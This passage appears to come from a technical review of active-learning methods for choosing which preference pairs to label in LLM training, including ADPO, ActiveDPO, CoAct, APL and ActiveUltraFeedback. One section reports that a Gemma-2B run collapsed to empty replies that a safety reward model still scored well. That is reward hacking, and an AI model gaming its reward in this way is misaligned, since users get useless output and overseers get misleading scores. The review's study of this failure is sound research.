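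They chose this mix to show the value of careful selection and expected random choice to do badly on it. With 2,000 labels each, the model trained with APO beat the one trained with random selection by 60 to 40, again as judged by the Mistral-based reward model. Both win rates therefore show that, on pools that suit it, APO recovers a simulated annotator's preferences faster than random choice.

APO chooses each batch from one set of scores and updates *V* only when the batch is complete. Near-copies can therefore enter the same batch, which is the problem Melo and colleagues found with BALD. On Anthropic-HH, the reward models were more accurate when Das and colleagues spread the same number of labels over 20 batches instead of five. That is consistent with smaller batches containing fewer near-copies, but they also trained the reward model after every batch, so using 20 batches meant more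 training.

Selection takes little compute. The developer runs the language model once over every response in the pool, stores the feature differences and keeps one matrix up to date. This works because the method assumes the features never change. Das and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that developers usually build a reward model by adding a linear layer to a language model. But they concede that developers usually train the rest of the network too, which changes the features with every batch of labels.

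### Requesting a label only above a threshold

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use the same norm to decide whether to request a label. In their theoretical algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), prompts arrive one at a time. For each prompt, the algorithm picks two responses and computes the uncertainty of the comparison. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold Γ, the algorithm requests a label and updates its matrix and its policy. Otherwise it leaves both unchanged and goes to the next prompt.

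The threshold Γ limits the total number of labels the algorithm can request. In the earlier example of pairs that differ only in length or only in politeness, let λ = 1 and Γ = 0.5. After *n* labels in one direction, the uncertainty there is 1/√(1 + *n*), which reaches 0.5 at the third label. APPO would request three labels on length and three on politeness, and then no more, however many prompts arrived. With Γ = 0.25, it would request 15 in each direction.

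For *d* features, the limit is roughly *d*/Γ². Ji and colleagues set Γ in proportion to Δ/√*d*, which gives a bound on the total number of labels over *T* prompts:

$$\text{Query}(T) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Δ is the smallest gap in reward, across all prompts, between the best response and one that isn't the best. When the gap is wide, rough estimates of the weights are enough to find the best response, so the algorithm can stop requesting labels early. The number of prompts does not appear in the bound.

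In the version they published in 2025, Ji and colleagues argue that assuming a gap is realistic because people can't perceive very small differences in quality. They point to UltraFeedback, where the smallest gap is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. But GPT-4 gave those scores, so the gap may reflect its grading scale more than human perception.

Even with that gap, the bound is far too loose to predict a budget. Mistral-7B, the base of the model that Ji and colleagues trained, has 4,096 features in its last layer. With rewards rescaled from 0 to 1, Δ is 0.05 and *d*²/Δ² is 6.7 billion, while the whole dataset has 62,000 comparisons. The developer also has to know Δ to set Γ. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but with a live annotator each trial could require new labels.

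### The practical version drops the norm

ADPO, the version for language models, trains with DPO and instead measures confidence by the absolute difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. If this margin is below the threshold Γ, ADPO requests a label. Otherwise, it treats the response with the higher implicit reward as the winner and trains on that self-label. (The 2024 paper reverses this inequality, but its explanation and results match the version given here.) With the default threshold of 1.5, ADPO requests a label unless the model gives one response more than an 82 percent chance of winning.

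This differs from the quantity in the theory. If people are evenly split over a type of comparison, its norm falls as labels accumulate, but its margin should stay near zero. ADPO will then keep requesting labels for it, as uncertainty sampling would. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of APPO doesn't apply directly to ADPO.

Since all implicit rewards start at zero, ADPO requests every label at first and skips some only once training has pushed their margins past the threshold. Computing the margins takes almost no extra compute, since DPO already needs the same probabilities. But the annotator has to answer during training. In the experiment below, ordinary DPO used about 65 comparisons per training step, so a run with human annotators would have to pause for answers several hundred times.

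### Half the labels, with and without selection

Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, revealing a stored label whenever ADPO requested one. GPT-4 produced these labels, although the paper describes them as human. They averaged the model's scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and truthfulness. The last column below leaves out TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

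| Training | Labels | Average of six tests | TruthfulQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 62.04 |
| DPO, whole dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 62.01 |
| ADPO without self-labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 61.87 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 61.70 |

ADPO matched DPO with about half the labels, but a DPO checkpoint that Ji and colleagues took after 35,700 labels scored just 0.06 points below the full DPO run. If the comparisons came in random order, as is usual, we can treat this checkpoint as a random baseline and conclude that the second half of the dataset added almost nothing to these scores. ADPO beat the checkpoint by 0.41 points with slightly fewer labels.

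The advantage also comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where ADPO gained almost four points. ADPO did better on two tests of reasoning and common sense but worse on the other three. Without TruthfulQA, its average is slightly below DPO's.

To find out what the self-labels contributed, Ji and colleagues ran ADPO without them, discarding every pair whose margin was above the threshold. They tried three thresholds, which used between 38,000 and 43,000 labels. The averages ranged from 58.44 to 58.50, all slightly below that of the early-stopped DPO run. The differences are small enough to be noise, but there is no sign that choosing pairs by margin worked better than using them without selection. Any gain from ADPO therefore came from training on pairs it had labelled itself.

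In their 2025 version, Ji and colleagues report similar results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers. ADPO matched or outperformed DPO with fewer than half the labels, both on UltraFeedback and in a second experiment with a Gemma-based model.

### What wrong self-labels cost

Suppose the model orders two responses wrongly by a margin of 1.5. Under DPO, a correct label would push it toward the right order with a gradient weight of 0.82, while a self-label pushes it further in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.18. If the model already has the order right, a self-label has the same effect as a correct label. If the annotator would have made a mistake, the self-label can be better. So self-labelling helps when the model's confident predictions are more reliable than the annotator's labels, and does damage when they aren't.

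Ji and colleagues varied the threshold, which changed how many of the 62,000 pairs the model labelled on its own. GSM8K is a test of grade-school math problems.

| Γ | Confidence needed to self-label | Labels bought | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 47.56 | 24.41 | 58.59 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 |
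| 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 | 58.80 |

At the lowest threshold, the model labelled about 46,000 pairs itself. Its math score fell to 20.39, below the 27.9 it had before any preference training, while its TruthfulQA score was the highest of all. A developer who watched only the average would miss these opposite changes and see a loss of less than one point from halving the labels again.

Ji and colleagues attribute ADPO's weaker results on some tests to overfitting and unstable training. The steady decline in math as self-labels increase suggests another cause: the model was often confident but wrong about which math answer was better. The 2024 experiments don't include the share of self-labels that contradicted the stored label, which would have settled the question.

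### Replacing fixed features with gradients

APO's features stay fixed while the language model learns. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with the gradient of the implicit reward, which shows how each of the model's parameters should change to raise a response's score. The uncertainty formula is the same, except that the difference between two gradients replaces *z*. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, its gradient with respect to the weights is the list of features, so APO's norm is a special case.

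A 7-billion-parameter model has far too many parameters for a matrix like *V*, so ActiveDPO computes gradients only for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train instead of the full model. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles and distances between gradients.

Lin and colleagues also made two changes relevant to APO's weaknesses. First, they update *V* after every choice within a batch, so a near-copy of a pair just chosen loses its high score. Second, they scale all gradients to the same length. Without scaling, the rule favored short responses, whose gradients tend to be larger. Scaling improved results on long-form questions and made little difference on summaries.

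In each round, Lin and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, had the current model write three responses to each, and chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs to label. A reward model trained on human judgements provided the labels and later scored the trained models. ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than random choice with the same number of labels, across Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, on Reddit summaries and long-form answers. Lin and colleagues plot the gains but don't state their size. In one Llama-2 experiment, the methods' rewards were nearly equal by the last round.

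APO and Active Preference Learning (APL), a rule based on the model's own confidence, gave inconsistent results, and APL did worse than random choice on Llama-2. The comparison with APO isn't quite fair, because Lin and colleagues kept its responses fixed but generated new ones from the current model for the other methods.

They also tested whether the best data depend on the model, which is the main reason for using the model's own gradients. They gave two copies of Gemma-2B different initial training, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one copy produced the lowest for the other. The test was small, but the result is evidence against any rule that selects the same pairs for every model.

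ActiveDPO requires more computation because it generates 3,000 responses and computes their gradients to obtain 50 labels, or 60 responses per label instead of two. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels typically cost far more than this extra computing. Their argument is much weaker if the annotator is a reward model, as it was in their experiments.

### CoAct: a gain that comes mostly from self-labels

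*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines bought labels with self-labels on math and physics problems. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. CoAct takes one with the most common final answer as the preferred response and one with the least common as the rejected response. If at least four or five of the eight solutions agree, it can keep this pair as a self-label.

CoAct requests 300 labels per round from GPT-5, which is given the reference answer to each problem. Half go to the problems where the model's answers agree least. The other half go to problems where the model's answers agree but may be wrong, which CoAct finds by selecting problems whose internal representations are far from those of problems GPT-5 has already confirmed. The model also writes new problems based on the confirmed ones and labels them itself.

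The abstract reports average improvements of 13.25 points on GSM8K, 8.19 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 13.16 on physics problems from WebInstruct. These are improvements over the untrained model. After four rounds, the gains over random choice with the same 1,200 bought labels were smaller:

| | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +9.0 | +2.4 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.3 | +4.8 | +9.8 |

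The WebInstruct test has only 156 problems, so its largest gain amounts to about 15 problems.

CoAct also trained on three to six times as much data as the random arm, using between 865 and 1,792 pairs per round compared with 300. Xu and colleagues ran versions of CoAct on Llama3-8B with parts removed, which makes it possible to separate the effect of choosing labels from that of the extra pairs.

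| Llama3-8B after four rounds | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.57 | 12.07 | 9.62 |
| CoAct's choice of labels only | 36.38 | 11.95 | 13.53 |
| With new problems | 39.85 | 13.34 | 13.89 |
| With self-labels | 41.23 | 12.12 | 15.21 |
| Full CoAct | 43.58 | 14.46 | 15.97 |

Selection alone accounts for 1.8 points of CoAct's 9.0-point gain on GSM8K, none of its gain on MATH and 3.9 points of its 6.4-point gain on WebInstruct. A version of APL that also trained only on annotators' labels beat CoAct's selection on all three datasets. As with ADPO, most of the benefit comes from pairs that no annotator labeled.

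A theorem by Xu and colleagues shows that if a fraction ε of the self-labels is wrong, and the errors are random, each self-label is worth at most (1 − 2ε)² of a correct one, which falls to zero at ε = 0.5. On GSM8K, GPT-5 agreed with about 80 percent of the preference labels that CoAct had built with Llama3-8B. That puts ε at about 0.2 and the value of a self-label at no more than about 0.36, so the 565 extra pairs in the first round were worth at most about 200 bought labels.

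But the errors were clustered. In the last round, when CoAct looked for confident mistakes among the GSM8K problems, about 83 percent of the pairs it picked were wrong. Such clusters teach the model a consistent error, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The danger was visible in the first round on MATH, where Llama3-8B could initially solve fewer than 5 percent of the problems. CoAct reached 8.5 percent in that round, while random choice reached 11.4. CoAct moved ahead only in the third round, once the model had become more accurate.

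Counting agreement among eight solutions also requires final answers to compare, and most preference data, such as two summaries of the same post, have none. These problems have reference answers, so a simple program could check the solutions and the developer wouldn't need to buy labels. The experiment therefore simulates scarce labels, on tasks that suit self-labelling unusually well.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues in their 2024 experiments tried buying labels for random pairs and letting the model label the remaining pairs it was confident about. That baseline would show whether self-labelling needs a selection rule.

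## Choosing by the model's own confidence: Active Preference Learning and its 2026 retest

Active Preference Learning (APL) requests labels for the response pairs whose implicit rewards are furthest apart, whereas ADPO requests them when the rewards are close together. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues developed APL's rule for DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) and found that it beat random choice over the first few hundred labels. In 2026, Oh and colleagues tested the rule on newer models with a much larger label budget, and random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 settings.

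### One round of the method

The full version of APL repeats five steps until the label budget runs out:

1. Draw prompts at random from a large pool and keep those on which the model's responses have the highest entropy.
2. Have the current model write two responses to each remaining prompt.
3. Compute the implicit reward of both responses and keep the 128 pairs with the largest difference.
4. Send those 128 pairs to the annotator.
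5. Reset the model to its starting weights and train it with DPO on every label bought so far.

Muldrew and colleagues also tested each ranking on its own, so that they could see which one mattered.

The entropy in step 1 measures how unpredictable the model's response to a prompt is. An exact figure would require a sum over every possible response, so they estimated it from *N* = 8 samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

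A question about the capital of France scores low on entropy because the model gives nearly the same answer each time and assigns it a high probability. A request for a poem scores high, but many different poems can be equally good, so high entropy doesn't mean that the model predicts people's preferences poorly.

The estimate also grows with length, because the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, or word fragments. If every token has a probability of one half, a ten-token response contributes 6.9 and a forty-token response 27.7. Prompts that call for long replies therefore tend to rank higher, even if the model is no less sure of each token.

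Step 3 does concern preferences, because the implicit reward difference shows which response the model predicts the annotator will choose, and how confidently. Computing this difference requires no ensemble or separate reward model. In the first round, however, every implicit reward is zero, so ranking by the difference can't improve on a random draw for the first 128 labels.

Both rankings require many extra responses. On the harder of their two tasks, Muldrew and colleagues generated 4,096 responses to choose 128 pairs by reward difference. That is 32 responses per label, compared with two for random choice. For the entropy step, they sampled eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts, which raised the total to about 540 per label.

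### Why a confidently wrong pair is worth a label

DPO gives the largest gradient weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin. Muldrew and colleagues based step 3 on this property. If the annotator rejects a response that the model strongly favors, the label corrects a mistake and produces a large update.

But the model may also be confident and right, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases before the pair is labeled. The table shows DPO's gradient weight in each case, and then the average over many pairs under two assumptions about the model's accuracy.

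| Reward difference | Model right | Model wrong | Average if right half the time | Average if as accurate as it is confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The average weight rises above 0.5, the weight of an exact tie, only if the model is wrong more often than right. If its confidence is well calibrated, pairs with a large reward difference get the least weight on average. The update also depends on how much the two responses differ, and pairs with a large reward difference may well differ more. Still, APL largely relies on the model being overconfident.

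That assumption is reasonable early in training. In the first round, Muldrew and colleagues trained on the same 128 labels for 50 or 70 passes, which can easily give a model strong preferences based on little evidence. When they later compared the model's predictions with the annotator's labels, the pairs APL had selected included many that the model had confidently ordered the wrong way, while randomly chosen pairs were spread fairly evenly across the range of predictions.

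However, the gradient argument applies only loosely to their procedure, because step 5 resets the model. Every pair therefore starts the new round of training with a weight of 0.5, including pairs the previous model got badly wrong. Those pairs can still help, because retraining on the older labels would tend to bring back the same mistakes, and the new labels counteract them.

### The gain over random choice in 2024

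Muldrew and colleagues tested APL on two tasks. In one, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continued the opening words of IMDb film reviews, and the annotator preferred positive, well-formed continuations. In the other, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

Active Preference Learning used GPT-4 as the annotator. Before GPT-4 was chosen, it and GPT-3.5 each judged the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60 percent, while random choices would agree half the time. GPT-4 also judged the win rates on 1,024 test prompts. On IMDb, the trained model's responses were compared with those of the model before preference training, and on TL;DR with human-written summaries. The results are averages over nine runs with different random seeds.

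| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Reward difference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| IMDb | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IMDb | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| IMDb | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TL;DR | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
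| TL;DR | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With 256 labels on IMDb, choosing by reward difference reached 0.82, compared with 0.76 for random choice. The standard errors are below 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. On TL;DR with 512 labels, the difference (0.60 compared with 0.56) is less certain because the standard errors are about 0.01.

Linear interpolation between the measured points suggests random choice would need about 450 labels to reach a win rate of 0.82 on IMDb, so APL saved roughly 190 labels, or 43 percent. At a win rate of 0.87, it again saved about 190, or 27 percent. On TL;DR, random choice ended at 0.56, and APL reached that with 256 labels, half as many. But random choice was already at 0.55 with 256 labels, and the curve is so flat there that an error of one percentage point in the win rate could erase the saving or double it. Random choice never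 reached 0.60, so the saving at that level is unknown.

The method saved GPT-4 calls. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed for summaries, 256 labels would take a person about 21 hours. People are also less consistent than GPT-4, so more of the model's apparent confident mistakes would be labelling errors, and DPO would weight them heavily in training.

Selecting by entropy alone helped little. On IMDb it matched random choice or did slightly worse until the last measurement. On TL;DR it was one or two points ahead from 256 labels on, with standard errors of about one to two points. Adding entropy to the reward difference gained two points on IMDb with 512 and 768 labels but made no consistent difference on TL;DR. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommended using the reward difference alone.

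They also tried a version on IMDb that uses less compute: it doesn't reset the model and takes a single training step on each new batch. APL beat random choice there too, over three runs. This version is closer to how Oh and colleagues later trained their models.

### The 2026 retest

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests the version of APL with both rankings, not the simpler one that Muldrew and colleagues recommended. Oh and colleagues used four models with about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B). They took 10,000 prompts for each task from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic-HH and from UltraFeedback. Before any selection, they trained every model for one pass on the preferred responses in the data.

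The 2026 retest used three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 as annotators. The reward models were DeBERTa, deliberately chosen as a weak one, Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong one, and Beaver-7B, which specializes in safety. In each setting, the same annotator provided the labels and judged how often the trained model beat its starting point. The retest also tracked average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check whether training had damaged the model's other abilities.

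Both arms used fresh responses from the current model, the same number of labels and the same training recipe, so the random baseline is fair. Each run took 625 steps with 64 pairs per step and used each pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels, or 13 times the most used in the 2024 experiments. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Task, model and annotator | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, APL |
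|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 0.855 | 0.785 | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 0.925 | 0.720 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 0.549 | 0.759 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
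| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 0.789 | 0.974 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 0.530 | 0.560 | −9.63 | −9.40 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that APL has no consistent advantage over random choice, but with GPT-5 annotators APL had the lower win rate in all six settings, by between 3 and 19 points. The 19-point gap, for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, is far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about one point for each method. On UltraFeedback with the full GPT-5, APL's win rate was 0.490, so 10,000 labels left Qwen2.5-7B no better than it was before.

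On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini, all three models ended up slightly more accurate with APL than with random choice, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. A developer who cares most about preserving general ability might therefore still consider APL, though its win rate was much lower.

The method also took 20.2 times as long as random choice. One cycle of selection and training took 180.93 seconds on an Nvidia H200 GPU, compared with 8.95 seconds. If the method reduced the number of labels needed, the price of a label would determine whether the extra GPU time was worthwhile, but in most of these settings it didn't save any labels.

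### Where APL prevented a collapse

APL's best results come from runs in which training on random pairs badly degraded the model. When trained on random pairs for harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost an average of about 10 points of accuracy with Beaver as annotator and 12 with DeBERTa. With APL, it lost almost no accuracy, and its win rates were about 20 points higher than with random pairs.

Such runs damage the model's responses as well as its test score. Oh and colleagues sampled 16 responses at intervals during a Gemma-2B run under Beaver. The average length fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 every response was empty, yet the model's win rate under Beaver was still above 0.70. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, which may be why a safety-trained reward model rates it well. Under DeBERTa, a collapsed Llama model answered a question about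 naphthalene with a remark about an election.

When the same annotator provides the preference labels and judges the win rate, the win rate can therefore rise while the model becomes useless. The accuracy columns are thus essential for comparing selection rules, especially if the annotator is a reward model.

However, the evidence that APL protects against collapse is thin. For Gemma-2B under Beaver, random choice's average loss of 9.55 points has a standard deviation of 15.90. This could reflect one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing, so a single run may explain the difference from APL. Across all 27 settings, random choice lost more than nine points on average in six, and APL did in three. On UltraFeedback with Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B collapsed under both methods. On the same dataset with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under APL but not under random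 choice.

If the protection is real, the entropy step could explain it. A model that always returns an empty reply to a prompt gives that reply a probability near one, so the prompt's entropy is near zero and APL drops it. Training then continues on prompts that still get a non-empty reply. Oh and colleagues did not test the two rankings separately, so this is a guess.

Neither method collapsed in any setting with a GPT-5 annotator. A better annotator therefore looks more dependable than APL for preventing collapse. Using a reward model with a good reputation isn't enough, since several of the collapses happened with Skywork.

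### Why the gain disappeared

Oh and colleagues give two main explanations. First, modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mostly adjusts their style, and almost any sample of pairs is enough for that. Second, the current model writes the candidate responses, so even a random pair is relevant to what it has to learn, and choosing at random provides variety with almost no extra effort.

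On-policy responses alone can't explain the difference from the 2024 results, because Muldrew and colleagues also generated new responses from the current model in every round, and APL still beat random choice. The point about the variety of a random sample applies more generally. In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) note that random choice is hard to beat when the data already cover the range of features fairly evenly.

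Stronger pretraining is a plausible cause. GPT-2 and the small Pythia model are much weaker than any model in the retest. Lin and colleagues also found that APL did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random choice on the larger Llama-2-7B, and they expect selection methods to perform more alike as models grow. But these studies also differ in their tasks, annotators and budgets, and nobody has run APL on an old model and a new one under the same conditions.

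Strong pretraining also predicts the wrong result for the GPT-5 settings. If almost any sample will do, APL should tie with random choice, not lose to it. The table of gradient weights suggests a reason for losing. Once the implicit rewards are fairly accurate, most pairs with a large difference are already in the right order, and DPO learns little from them. Lin and colleagues explain their own results in this way. On Llama-2, APL did well in the first round on both of their datasets and badly in later ones. (The very first selection can't owe anything to reward differences, so part of the early lead may be luck or the work of the entropy step.)

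If that is right, the size of the label budget may matter more than the age of the model. On IMDb, the reward-difference rule's lead over random choice fell from six points at 256 labels to three at 512 and two at 768, though some of that decline is inevitable as win rates approach 1. On TL;DR, a harder task on which the model probably stayed wrong for longer, the lead grew from one point to four over a similar range. The retest ran to about 10,000 labels, and its tables report only end-of-training results, so they wouldn't show an early lead that later vanished.

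Each setting also had only three runs. Where some runs collapsed, the win rates varied too much to detect a gain of the size Muldrew and colleagues found. This matters less for the GPT-5 settings, where the runs agreed closely and showed a loss instead of a gain.

The retest's title is broader than its experiments support. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and they say that methods based on diversity might do better. APL has nothing to stop a batch from filling up with similar pairs, and BAL-PM's uncertainty scores were useful on Reddit posts only after a term was added to prevent this. The experiments also used no model with more than 7 billion parameters, so they can't show whether larger models leave even less room for selection.

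### A baseline that runs the rule backwards

Xu and colleagues compared CoAct with three rules they credit to Muldrew and colleagues. One, "Pref Certainty", computes the difference in implicit reward between two responses, as APL does. But according to the appendix by Xu and colleagues, it then selects the pairs with the smallest difference. The baseline that adds entropy does the same in its second stage.

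The mistake is easy to make because active learning usually means asking about whatever the model is least sure of. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it in roughly those terms. The mistake also makes the baseline resemble the ADPO of Ji and colleagues. Unless the code differs from the description, the CoAct results do not test APL as Muldrew and colleagues defined it.

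That applies to a comparison in the previous section, where a version of APL beat CoAct's own choice of labels on all three datasets. The version in question was the reversed rule with the entropy step. Without that step, the reversed rule had the following lead over random choice after four rounds, in percentage points:

| | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | +2.7 | −1.0 | +4.9 |
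| Qwen3-4B | +0.5 | −0.4 | +7.1 |

Choosing pairs with small differences may be sensible on these tasks. GPT-5 had the reference answer to each problem, so when the model couldn't rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, the label showed which was correct. With summaries of Reddit posts, the same rule would often select pairs on which people disagree.

A second discrepancy is that Xu and colleagues kept only twice as many prompts after the entropy step as they meant to label. They say that they followed Muldrew and colleagues in this, but the original experiments kept 16 times as many on TL;DR and 31 times as many on IMDb. Keeping only twice as many leaves far fewer prompts to choose from by reward difference, so the selection depends much more on entropy.

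CoAct's baseline uses the opposite rule from APL, so its gains on math and physics don't replicate APL's results. Counting them as a replication would also make the evidence look more contradictory than it is. With its original rule, APL helped two models of about 0.8 billion parameters and Gemma-2B in Lin and colleagues' tests, but gave no consistent benefit in the retest.

Other work also favors smaller differences than APL selects. Kveton and colleagues used APL's original rule, which picks the largest differences first, as a baseline. Their own rule multiplies each pair's feature difference by the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's predicted probability that one response wins, so pairs with near-certain outcomes score low. (They call it ADPO, the same name Ji and colleagues use for a different method.) In simulations that matched their theory, its largest prediction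 error was never higher than that of APL's rule or random choice. With Llama-3.2 and Phi-3, accuracy showed no clear pattern, which they attributed to many responses being similar in quality.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, argue for choosing pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide variety of responses. Their argument is about training a reward model, and the best pairs for DPO could be different. Kveton and colleagues' rule also selects for variety, so its results can't isolate the effect of small differences. None of these experiments ran a cleaner test, which would take one pool of pairs and label the same number in each of three arms, chosen for the largest differences, for the smallest differences, and at random.

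## Choosing two responses out of thirty: ActiveUltraFeedback

ActiveUltraFeedback, which Melikidze and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, comes close to such a test. Every selection rule picks one pair per prompt from the same candidate responses, and the rules range from pairing two responses of nearly equal quality to pairing the best with the worst. Unlike APL, ActiveUltraFeedback measures the gap between responses with a separate reward model.

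The pipeline labels a pair of responses for each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The rules determine which two of thirty responses the annotator compares, but they don't select the prompts.

### From thirty responses to one label

The responses come from thirty open models in 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. For variety, the pipeline randomly instructs each model to be helpful, truthful or honest. It then goes through the prompts in batches of 64 and repeats four steps:

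1. A reward model predicts a score for every response, with an error range.
2. The selection rule uses the scores and ranges to pick two responses to each prompt.
3. The judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, scores both, and the response with the higher score becomes the preferred one.
4. The reward model trains for another 100 steps on the labels collected so far.

The reward model is an ensemble of 20 small networks that all take the output of one frozen 4-billion-parameter language model as input. The predicted score is the average of the 20 networks' scores, and the error range extends one or two standard deviations to either side. Two training penalties keep these ranges meaningful. The first discourages scores far from zero. Without it, one network could score every response higher than another does by a constant amount, which would look like disagreement. The second keeps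 each network near its random starting weights so that the 20 don't all settle on one solution, and it weakens as labels accumulate.

Melikidze and colleagues describe this ensemble as an epistemic neural network. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define the term as a network that takes both the data and a random index *z* as inputs. In an ensemble, *z* is the member's number. For a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck, a predicted probability of 0.5 for "rabbit" at every *z* means that people are split, while predictions that change with *z* mean that the network needs more labels. The error ranges in ActiveUltraFeedback measure this variation across *z*, which is the epistemic uncertainty.

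The ensemble reads an unchanged language model, one of the reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which had already learned from a large collection of preference pairs before the pipeline collected its first label. Melikidze and colleagues write in a plain-language summary for the conference that labels are especially expensive for questions that require expert knowledge. A team working on such questions may not have a good reward model to start from, and the experiments don't show how well the rules would work without one.

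The judge rates each response on four qualities, using only whole numbers from 1 to 5. For each quality, the pipeline averages the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, so two responses that would both get a 5 usually still end up with slightly different scores. Letting the judge reason first lowered its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing labels from 76.7 to 73.5 percent, because it then gave almost all the probability to one score and ties reappeared. The judge is a Qwen model that is also one of the thirty models writing responses, so it sometimes scores its own work.

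### Four rules on one prompt

Suppose the ensemble gives four responses these invented scores:

| Response | Predicted score | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |

**InfoMax** picks the pair whose outcome is least certain. It measures this uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest win probabilities that the error ranges allow. In the best case for C, it scores 2.0 and D scores −1.5, which gives C a 97 percent chance of winning. In the worst case, C scores −1.0 and D scores 0.5, which gives C an 18 percent chance. The difference of 79 percentage points is the largest for any pair, so InfoMax picks C and D.

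**Double Thompson Sampling (DTS)** looks for the best response. It draws a random score for each response from its error range and picks the response with the highest score. It then redraws the scores until a different response has the highest, and picks that one too. C's score is at most 2.0 and A's is at least 2.5, so neither C nor D can have the highest score, and DTS picks A and B.

**Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)**, one of the two new rules, picks the response with the highest draw in one set and the response with the lowest draw in another. Here A has the highest draw about 75 percent of the time, and B has it the rest of the time. D has the lowest draw about 81 percent of the time, and C otherwise has it. DRTS therefore picks A and D about 61 percent of the time, B and D 20 percent, A and C 14 percent, and B and C 5 percent.

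**DeltaUCB**, the other new rule, involves no randomness. It picks the pair with the highest best-case win probability, which is the pair with the largest distance from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. Here it picks A and D, because the largest distance is 5.0, from the top of A's range to the bottom of D's.

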